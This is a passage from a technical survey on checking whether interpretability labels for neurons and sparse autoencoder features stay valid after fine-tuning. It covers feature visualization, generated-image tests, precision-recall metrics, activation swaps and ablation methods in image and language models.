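The gap is zero when the two sets of directions span the same region. To reduce it, the researchers rotate the decoder towards the new text's main directions and then adjust it to fit about 2,000 activations from that text. They leave the encoder unchanged.

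In one test, the researchers ran GPT-2 Small on prompts designed to provoke false answers and repaired the decoder of a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The repair reduced the gap from 7.63 to 1.59. They then removed the 32 features that the transcoder ranked as most important and measured how far the model's score for its answer dropped. On a normalised scale, the drop was 0.74 with the original decoder and 0.96 with the repaired one, so the repaired decoder was better at identifying features that mattered. A smaller gap does not guarantee a larger drop, however, because the rotation alone reduced the gap to zero but produced a drop of only 0.44.

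Comparing top-activating inputs cannot detect this repair. The encoder has not changed, so every feature keeps the same top-activating inputs on every dataset, even if its contribution to the output reverses. On a prompt where the model should predict "American", the same three features had the same activations with both decoders, but their total contribution to nationality words relative to other words was −0.55 with the original decoder and +1.39 with the repaired one.

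The same property limits what the repair can do for Karne's features. If the "political leaders" feature is inactive on a Serbian sentence, it contributes nothing, whatever its direction. Reducing the miss rate would require changing the encoder or adding features.

### Adding other inputs to the probing dataset

Karne suggests drawing the top-activating examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent inputs, but tested neither idea. Adding Serbian sentences to the probing dataset would allow a consistency check to detect changes in the response to Serbian, though how well it did so would depend on how the researcher used those sentences.

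Mixing test inputs in different languages and scripts into one large dataset makes them much less useful. Suppose a label's score is the average over all inputs, 1% of which are Serbian. If fine-tuning lowers the score on Serbian from 0.9 to 0.5, the overall score falls by only 0.004. Separate lists and miss rates for each language and script would show the change clearly. Translations of the same sentences are especially useful, because a difference between their miss rates cannot come from a difference in subject.

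Testing a feature on enough inputs of one kind can support a fairly strong claim about that kind. If the feature is active on all of 300 randomly chosen Serbian news sentences about political leaders, its miss rate for such sentences is very likely below 1%. Neither this bound nor the guarantee that Yan and colleagues derived for labels covers new inputs from a different source than the sample.

The number of kinds of text to test grows quickly because languages, document types and levels of formality combine. Twenty languages, ten document types and five levels of formality make 1,000 combinations, which would require 300,000 sentences at 300 each. Testing each language and each document type separately does not cover the combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) illustrates this with three artificial concepts. The training data combined the first concept with the second and the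 second with the third. A sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct inputs that combined the first with the third, even though its training had included the correct value of each concept.

No finite dataset can rule out every failure of this sort, because two features could have identical activations on everything in it and different activations on some other input. Real features are not arbitrary, so results on similar inputs are still evidence, but it can be hard to judge which inputs a model treats as similar. For instance, changing only the alphabet of a Serbian sentence raised the miss rate at layer 53 from 25.6% to 34.6%. A label would be safer to reuse if it named the kinds of input it had been tested on, such as "political leaders (English and Russian news)".

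## Image neurons tested on synthetic and generated images

Researchers can test image neurons on artificial images. They either adjust the pixels of an image until it activates one neuron as strongly as possible, or ask an image generator to draw what the neuron's label describes.

### Images optimised for one neuron

A list of top-activating inputs contains the best images in a dataset. Feature visualization searches among all possible images instead:

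1. Start with random noise.
2. Calculate how much the neuron's activation would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat, often several hundred times.

If *x* is the image and *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation, each step replaces *x* with *x* + η∇*a*(*x*), where the gradient ∇*a*(*x*) consists of the answers from step 2 and η sets the size of the change. Researchers usually also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps, so that the result does not depend on the exact position of a few pixels.

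These steps don't require the result to look like a photograph, and it usually doesn't. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) used a standard version of the method on the class neurons in the last layer of five image networks, then had each network classify the images made for it. Each network assigned only between 16% and 60% of its images to the intended class. An image made for the "candle" neuron may activate that neuron strongly but activate another class's neuron more.

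Their own method produces more natural images by matching activations in earlier layers to those from real pictures. In ResNet-50, the share of correctly classified images rose from 21% to 99.9%. They suggest using the method to study what neurons encode after pruning or transfer to a new task, which would make it a kind of consistency check. But for neurons inside the network, the method imitates patches of real pictures that strongly activate the neuron, so agreement between the old and new visualizations would partly repeat the agreement between the old and new top-activating images.

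### Whether the network processes them as it does photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether images optimised to activate a neuron do so through the same units in earlier layers as photographs. They used an unaltered Inception-V1, an image network from 2015, and optimised images for neurons in its last layer, where each neuron's class is known. If an image optimised for the "cat" neuron shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

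They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and used only photographs that the network classified correctly. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images caused. They averaged this over three kinds of pair:

- *S*: two photographs of the same class
- *D*: two photographs of different classes
- *V*: a photograph and a visualization of the same class

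The score for a layer is (*V* − *D*) / (*S* − *D*). It is 1 if a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as the photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than an airplane photograph does.

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. The low scores continued into layers that earlier researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. They would matter little if they were confined to the first few layers, which respond to edges and colours that a good visualization need not reproduce.

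A last-layer neuron can still activate strongly on such an image because the neuron adds up weighted signals from the previous layer, and many combinations of signals give a high total. The optimisation finds one of these combinations, whether or not any photograph produces it.

The correlation also depends on layout, because each position in a unit's grid counts as a separate value. The largest layer has 802,816 values per image. A visualization that repeats a cat's eye across the picture would correlate poorly with photographs of one cat in the middle, even if the same units detected the eyes in both. Averaging each unit's grid before comparing the images would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

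Geirhos and colleagues checked whether the visualizations failed simply because they were unusual. They recalculated *S* and *D* with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains none of the classes the network was trained to recognize. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. However, this check compares unfamiliar photographs with each other. Comparing ordinary cat photographs with drawings of cats would be closer to the test on visualizations.

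Visualizations can still be useful despite the low scores. In earlier experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people who had seen a unit's visualizations were better than chance at picking which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did even better after seeing photographs that activated the unit.

### What a maximum says about the rest of a function

The same researchers also asked what a perfect visualization could reveal. They treat a neuron as a function *f* that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. The visualization provides the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values, *f*max and *f*min. The user then applies some rule to predict *f*(*x*) for other images.

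A rule that guesses the midpoint, (*f*max + *f*min)/2, for every image is never wrong by more than (*f*max − *f*min)/2. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every function *f*, there is another function *f*′ with the same visualization on which the rule is wrong by at least (*f*′max − *f*′min)/2 for some image. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall as their inputs increase.

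An example with a single input between 0 and 1 shows why. One neuron stays near 0 until the input is almost 1, then rises sharply to 1. Another jumps almost to 1 as soon as the input leaves 0. Both reach their minimum of 0 when the input is 0 and their maximum of 1 when the input is 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at an input of 0.5, one activation is near 0 and the other is near 1. The visualization therefore can't show which end of the range the activation is closer to, and any prediction made from it is wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of the neurons.

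The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions. If the function is linear and has one input, its two end points determine the rest. With two inputs, even a linear function can be impossible to recover, and an image has thousands of pixels. A known limit on how much the activation can change between similar images also helps, if the limit is low enough.

Top-activating photographs have the same weakness, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, because two functions can share their ten highest points and differ everywhere else. For a consistency check, *f* could be a neuron before fine-tuning and *f*′ the same neuron afterwards, so an identical visualization would be compatible with very different responses to most photographs. The theorem covers the worst case and does not establish how often this happens. Light fine-tuning probably changes most neurons much less than the theorem allows *f*′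 to differ from *f*.

### Drawing the label and counting the responses

Image generators make it possible to test a label without optimising anything for the neuron. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, take a proposed label, have a generator such as Stable Diffusion draw pictures of it, and run them through the network. The label's activation rate is

activation rate = generated pictures with an activation above *T* / all generated pictures,

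where *T* is the level that only 1% of the images in the probing dataset exceed. One neuron in ResNet-18 had two candidate labels, both drawn from its top-activating images. "Curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98% and "small round beards" only 26%, so the researchers rejected the second.

In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, their labels had an average rate of 86%, compared with 58% for labels from CLIP-Dissect. But the 86% excludes labels that scored below the initial average. With those labels included, the average is 73%, which is probably fairer to compare with the 58%.

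A list of top images shows what is present when the neuron is highly active, while the activation rate measures how often the neuron is highly active when the concept is present. A label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to pets, should therefore have a low activation rate. But a label that is too narrow, such as "terrier" for a neuron that responds to all dogs, can score perfectly because every picture of a terrier may activate the neuron.

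The rate should also be compared with the rate for generated pictures of other things. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which Zaigrajew and colleagues tested their labels, makes this comparison for a related score, the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph does. For class neurons in four networks, the correct label scored 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

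### Running the test on a changed model

To check an old label after fine-tuning, a researcher could generate the pictures once, save them, and calculate the activation rate in both models. This tests the label directly if the researcher keeps low-scoring labels, which Ji and colleagues discard when they search for labels.

The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the old threshold *T* or recalculate it from the changed model's activations. These made-up figures are for a neuron labelled "dog" that had a rate of 90% before fine-tuning:

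| What fine-tuning did | Rate with old threshold | Rate with new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Halved all activations | 10% | 90% |
| Made horses activate the neuron more than dogs | 90% | 40% |
| Ended the response to dogs | 2% | 2% |

A neuron that still responds to its concept, but more weakly, seems to have lost it if the old threshold is kept. A new threshold can mislead when a dog neuron also starts responding to horses, because the horses raise the threshold and many dogs fall below it, although the neuron responds to dogs as strongly as before. Reporting the rates under both thresholds makes it easier to tell these cases apart, and testing the neuron on generated pictures of horses would confirm the second case.

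### Errors from the image generator

The generator may cause a low rate. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, paired 793 photographs of scenes with generated pictures meant to contain the same objects. They compared the activations of 64 neurons in a small layer added to a scene classifier. Of these, 42 had lower average activation on the generated pictures when the generator used only a text description, and 53 did when it also used the photograph. If the two kinds of picture were equivalent, we would expect about 32.

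For neurons whose label matched an object in the scene, the photograph produced higher activation than the text-only pictures in 66% of comparisons and than the other pictures in 74%. The figures were above 90% for neurons chosen because they were highly active on the photograph, but these exaggerate the difference, since a neuron chosen for unusually high activation on one picture tends to be less active on almost any other. Mildly compressing the photographs did not reproduce the difference for neurons with matching labels, but stronger blurring could account for part of it.

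Kopf and colleagues found the opposite, with class neurons slightly more active on generated pictures than on photographs of the same class. This may be because a generator asked for a coffee mug draws a large, typical one, which strongly activates a neuron trained to recognise mugs. A generator is more likely to make mistakes when asked for a scene with a dozen listed objects.

Some labels are hard for an image generator to depict. Kopf and colleagues mention abstract labels such as "white objects" and concepts missing from the generator's training data. Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite images, for which the generated pictures had the wrong perspective and texture. The average rate for this network was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes. Poor depiction is a particular problem after a model is fine-tuned on specialised images, such as blood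 cells, because testing the old label may require pictures that the generator cannot make.

A generator may also be unable to control a property that matters. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used generated pictures to test descriptions of neurons in the monkey visual system. Some of these neurons respond to edges at one particular angle, but the generator could not be told what angle to produce, so the researchers rotated every picture and kept the best result. Keeping the best result makes success by luck more likely, so the control pictures need the same rotations. If each of 36 rotations had an independent 1% chance of passing a threshold, at least one would pass about 30% of the time.

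The opposite error occurs when a wrong label gets a high rate. Generated cows will often stand on grass, so a neuron that detects grass could be mistaken for a cow neuron. Generating images of cows on a beach would expose the mistake.

Using the same pictures before and after fine-tuning removes only some of these problems from the comparison. For example, if fine-tuning makes a network more tolerant of blur, a neuron can activate more often on slightly blurred pictures of dogs even if its response to sharp photographs of dogs hasn't changed.

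### When photographs and synthetic images disagree

Agreement on photographs and agreement on synthetic images are separate facts, and neither implies the other. Here are invented activations for one neuron before and after two different rounds of fine-tuning:

| Image | Before | After version A | After version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image optimised for the original neuron | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Dog photograph 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
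| Dog photograph 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Horse photograph | 3 | 3 | 9 |

In version A, a check on photographs shows no change, but the optimised image has lost most of its effect. In version B, the optimised image works as well as before, although the neuron now responds most strongly to the horse. Both results are possible because the optimised image can activate the neuron through earlier units that photographs hardly activate, and fine-tuning can alter one route without altering the other. Geirhos and colleagues also describe work in which researchers deliberately altered models so that a neuron's top images or its synthetic image changed while the models' outputs hardly did.

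A synthetic image optimised for the original model may often stop activating the neuron strongly after the model is changed, because the optimisation fits every pixel to the old weights and even a small change could spoil the fit. Optimising a new image for the changed model avoids this problem, but the search starts from random noise, so the comparison also needs several runs on the original model to measure how much the images vary by chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. If a neuron's visualisation changes from a dog's face to something unrecognisable, that is a reason to test the label on more photographs, but not enough to reject it.

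## GPT-2 XL: explanations tested as predictions and as causal claims

Labeling a neuron "dog" implies that it activates on dogs and stays inactive on other things. The activation rate that Ji and colleagues calculated from generated pictures tests only the first claim. Huang and colleagues tested both claims for neurons in a language model, then asked whether the model uses the concept the label names.

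Huang and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 of its neurons and to score each explanation. Using only the explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on some text excerpts, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues chose 300 of these neurons at random, so their results describe the explanations most likely to be right.

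### Counting errors in both directions

The researchers treated each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on a piece of text if, and only if, the text fits the explanation. They tested it with two sets of sentences:

- **Text that fits the explanation.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence around each.
- **Text that activates the neuron.** The researchers searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the explanation.

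These sets give two measures:

precision = texts that fit and activate the neuron / texts that fit

recall = texts that fit and activate the neuron / texts that activate the neuron

(Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the neuron as a detector and grade it against the concept.)

The average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons were inactive on about a third of the examples of their own concept. The average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the text that activated them was about something else. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56. It fell to 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations do contain information about their neurons. Within this group, however, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was -0.1). All 300 GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a correlation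 would have been hard to detect.

The errors often had a pattern. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to days after the word "on" but not to other days. It also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", activated about as strongly on words like "major" and "enormous". Among 100 explanations that missed some of what activated their neuron, Huang and colleagues found at least six where the missed words were opposites of the labelled concept. More often, the missed words were unrelated to the label but shared a theme of their own, which suggests that the neuron responds to several concepts.

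The cut-off at zero makes the test strict, because a very weak activation counts as much as the strongest one. OpenAI's researchers had claimed only that a high-scoring explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. An explanation could be accurate for strong activations and still have a recall of 0.50. Repeating the test with higher cut-offs would show how many errors come from weak activations.

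Vague wording causes a further problem. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and others have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If a neuron with that second label starts to activate on question marks after fine-tuning, one person may decide the label still holds and another that it doesn't. They could avoid this disagreement by listing, before the model changes, examples of text that the label covers and text that it excludes.

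### Why top-activating inputs favour broad labels

A common way to test a label is to show people a neuron's top-activating inputs and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. People see only inputs that activate the neuron, so they cannot notice inputs that fit the label but don't activate it.

In their six-picture example, the neuron activates on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Four possible labels score as follows:

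| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has the same recall as the correct label, "pet", and "dog" and "cat" have the same precision as "pet". Only intersection over union gives "pet" a higher score than the other three labels. The activation rate from generated pictures is a form of precision, so "terrier" can get a perfect rate for a neuron that responds to all dogs.

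Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two weaknesses into sanity checks for metrics. Each check starts with a neuron, its correct label, and a record of which inputs the label fits.

- The **Missing Labels Test** removes about half of the fitting inputs from the record at random, as if the label were too narrow.
- The **Extra Labels Test** adds random inputs until the record is about twice as long, as if the label were too broad.

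A useful metric should give the altered record a lower score. The researchers required a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons. They tested 18 metrics on neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. These are some of the results for the real neurons:

| Metric | Score dropped with missing labels | Score dropped with extra labels |
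|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Pearson's correlation, half the sample from top inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Pearson's correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Five metrics passed every version of the tests: Pearson's correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs.

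Most of the failures involved neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a label fits exactly the ten photographs, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron. If the label is broadened to fit ten others too, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9998, but intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. This problem especially affects sparse autoencoder features.

The table also helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in highly rated explanations. OpenAI took half of each sample from top-activating excerpts, which makes correlation closer to a measure of recall.

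Generated images cause the opposite bias. Researchers usually compare them with photographs from an existing dataset and assume that none of the photographs show the concept, but some do, so labels are missing from the start. Kopf and colleagues' benchmark score, which relies on such a comparison, dropped for only 53% of real neurons in the Missing Labels Test. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did, and combining the results.

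The sanity checks can rule out a metric but cannot show that it is reliable. Cosine similarity passes both, but its value changes if a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations. In a separate test on neurons with known concepts, Pearson's correlation was the best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall.

### A broad label can survive any change

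Suppose fine-tuning changes the pet neuron so that it activates only on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. The old and new top three pictures don't overlap, but "animal" fits all six. Someone who checks only whether the old label fits the new top inputs will conclude that the neuron hasn't changed.

A better metric doesn't solve this problem by itself. For "animal", recall is 1, and precision and intersection over union are both 0.5, before and after fine-tuning. The better metric does let the researcher see before fine-tuning that "animal" is a worse explanation than "pet", because "animal" scores 0.5 and "pet" scores 1. But if the researcher switches to "pet", its score falls from 1 to 0 after fine-tuning.

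A successful check means less when the label is broader. A label that fits the whole probing dataset always passes, and one that fits 90% of it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of fitting all ten inputs chosen at random. The second label could therefore pass even if the neuron's new top ten inputs were unrelated to the old ones.

Conversely, a label that is too narrow can seem to fail even though the neuron still detects the same thing. For example, if a pet neuron is labeled "dog", a small shift in activations could make most of its top-activating inputs cats. Measuring a label's precision and recall on the original model shows which of these errors to expect. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measuring them on inputs that weren't used to produce the label, because a label tends to fit the inputs it came from unusually well.

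### Swapping activations between inputs

High precision and recall would still not show that the model uses what the neuron detects. To test this, Huang and colleagues took a neuron's activation on one input and inserted it while the model processed another. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". For a neuron whose label is about locations, the test could go like this:

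1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The capital of Canada is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. See whether the model answers "Paris" instead of "Ottawa".

If the neuron carries the location, the answer should be "Paris". The researchers counted how often swaps produced the predicted answer, using 256 pairs of inputs for each task. They used only inputs that the model completed correctly without a swap. They swapped activations at the word that named the concept (here the country) in the first half of the network, and at the last word of the prompt in the second half.

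A single neuron is unlikely to represent a whole country, so the researchers also swapped groups of neurons with similar explanations. The groups covered numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time and plurals, which account for 27% of the explanations. Each concept was tested with two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or putting a verb in the past tense. The researchers ranked neurons by how strongly GPT-4's explanations connected them with the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they also ranked the neurons at random and by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs.

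Neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better on numbers, but much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Middle and later layers had a clear effect only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together. Swapping a single neuron did not change the output as predicted on any task.

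The explanations were a bad guide to which neurons carried the concept. The layers did contain the concept, since neurons chosen by their activations did so much better. Some of the explained neurons may still have contributed, because a neuron that supplied a hundredth of the information about the country would rarely change "Ottawa" to "Paris" by itself. Measuring the change in the probability of "Paris" would detect such small contributions better.

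The explanations also described what activated the neurons, not how the neurons affected the model's behavior. A failed task is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the neuron might matter in another task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that each failure should reduce confidence in the explanation.

Researchers could run the same swaps before and after fine-tuning to test whether a neuron still plays the same role. For each test, they would need to use activations recorded from the model being tested. Inserting the old model's activation for "France" into the new model could fail simply because the new model represents France differently.

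### Choosing a replacement value

A swap replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a chosen input, while ablation replaces it with zero, an average or its activation on a random input. These replacements can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten two-choice questions about capitals. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose activations seemed most important for the correct answer and replaced those activations in several ways.

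Setting all 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with averages, or with their values on other capital questions, made almost no difference.

This is because these neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. A typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53, and the typical difference from the neuron's average on the other questions was only 0.12. Setting an activation to zero (zero ablation) therefore changed it by about 20 times that difference. The model depended on these nearly constant activations, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about a particular country. If someone had labelled the neurons "capital cities", zero ablation would have seemed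 to confirm the label.

Zeroing and resampling agreed more closely in a second experiment, which used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the correct answer is Scar. In Qwen3-1.7B, the two replacements reduced the preference for the correct answer over the intermediate one by 1.31 and 1.37 times its original size, so the model typically came to prefer the intermediate answer. Here the neurons' activations did depend on the question. This is a small, single-author study with at most 11 such questions per model, but the disagreement in the first experiment is large and has a simple explanation.

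The three replacements answer different questions and create different unusual states:

| Replacement | If the neuron's activation hardly varies | If it varies between inputs | How the state can be unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removes the steady signal | Removes the steady signal and the variation | Zero may be far from any normal activation |
| Mean | Changes almost nothing | Removes the variation | The neuron may never take its average value |
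| Value from another input | Changes almost nothing | Inserts information about the other input | The value is real, but may not occur together with the other neurons' values |

For example, a neuron that is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest averages 5, a value it never takes. Its activation on "France" is a normal value, but the model may never have combined that value with other neurons' activations on "Canada".

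Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* against the objection that it puts a model into unnatural states. They trained small models with most of their weights at zero, then looked for the smallest group of components that could do a simple Python task while all the others were fixed at their average values. They argue that an unnatural average matters only if the group depends on the averaged component. Even then, they argue, it should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make the group look better at the task than it is.

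That argument applies to the claim that a component is unnecessary because the model performs well without it, but not to the claim that a neuron is important because removing it hurts performance. In the second case, any harm from the unnatural state makes the neuron look more important, as may have happened with Yavuz's neurons.

Gao and colleagues found resampling a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. They also found that swaps between matched inputs can miss necessary components. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so a swap replaces the name with itself, and the components that copy it to the end of the prompt appear to have no effect.

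If fine-tuning lowers a neuron's steady activation from 2.5 to 0.5, zero ablation will probably have a smaller effect afterward, even if the neuron's activation still varies between inputs as it did before. Also running mean or resample ablation would help separate a change in the steady signal from a change in the information that varies between inputs.

### Activating a dormant pathway

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also swap activations along a direction, which combines several neurons. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and *p* and *p*′ measure how far the activations on the current input and the other input extend along it, then

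patched activation = original activation + (*p*′ − *p*)**v**.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input. For an input *x*, the units have activations *x*, 0 and *x*, and

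output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3.

Here is what happens when the input is 1 and the swapped values come from an input of 5:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps change the output to 5, but only unit 3 normally carries the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while unit 2 can affect the output but is always 0. Swapping along the combined direction changes unit 2 based on the variation in unit 1, which gives unit 2 a nonzero activation that no input can produce.

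Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the order of the names, but that the neurons in layer 8 contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to find a direction among those neurons that would make the model act as if the names were in the other order. They compared several swaps:

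| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in layer 8 | -8% | 0% |
| The direction found among them | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer, but swapping a single direction among them nearly halved the model's preference for it. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output eliminated most of this drop. That part should be irrelevant, so Makelov and colleagues conclude that it activated a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, kept most of its effect in the same test, still reducing the preference by 127.5%.

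In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the optimisation method, agree that such effects will be common. They object to calling them illusions, because the effects are facts about how the network works. Activations naturally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that really carries a concept can also have a component that later layers ignore.

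To show this, they applied the removal test to unit 3 in the small network. Without its ignored part, the direction for unit 3 becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. By this test, the network's real pathway would count as an illusion.

However, the swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and the figure of 1.8 comes from using the shortened direction without restoring its length. Wu and colleagues note that the original study's code does restore it, and they say that this would make the discrepancy larger. By the formula, restoring the length changes the output to 5, which removes the discrepancy. But the direction between units 1 and 2 also gives 5 after the same treatment, because both directions reduce to the same one. The test therefore cannot distinguish the real pathway from the dormant one in this network, which supports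 the more general objection. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe the distinction as artificial in this example, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden units swaps the roles of the two pathways.

The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues think that finding a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since their own studies often find much higher rates, including one of about 85%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a task, so a component that consistently halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. But swapping the whole layer did not weaken the correct answer at all. This is hard to explain if the layer normally carries the order of the names, unless it contains two signals that cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues think is unlikely.

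For checking a neuron's label, the name matters less than whether any input uses the pathway. If fine-tuning changes the weight of unit 2 in the small network from 2 to 0, every input still produces the same activations and output, so the top-activating inputs are also the same. But swapping along the direction between units 1 and 2 now gives an output of 1 instead of 5. This is a real difference between the two networks, as Wu and colleagues would say, but it is no reason to change a label that describes how the units respond to inputs.

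### Describing a feature by what it makes the model say

Another approach is to derive the label from a feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The first applies the model's final layer directly to the feature's direction, much as Davies did with neurons' weights, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The second amplifies the feature while the model runs and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. A language model then summarises the list in a description.

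The researchers compared these output-centric descriptions with labels from top-activating inputs, and also tested descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence. The combined descriptions did best overall at predicting what activates a feature and how it affects the text. For a consistency check, however, separate labels are useful. If fine-tuning changes what activates a feature but not what it promotes, a combined label will be only partly right, but with separate labels, one can tell which part has changed.

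Each way of finding the tokens has a weakness when the model changes. One way, applying the final layer directly to a feature, skips the layers in between, so it cannot detect a change in how those layers use the feature. A label found this way may therefore seem stable, as most of Davies's labels did after chat training, even if the feature's effect on the text has changed.

Amplification includes the intermediate layers, but it may push the feature beyond any activation it has on real text and activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. It is safer to set the feature to a high activation that it reaches on ordinary text, such as its 99th percentile among the inputs on which it is active. This value should be calculated separately for each model, because if fine-tuning has halved all of a feature's activations, the old model's 99th percentile may be far outside the new model's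 normal range.
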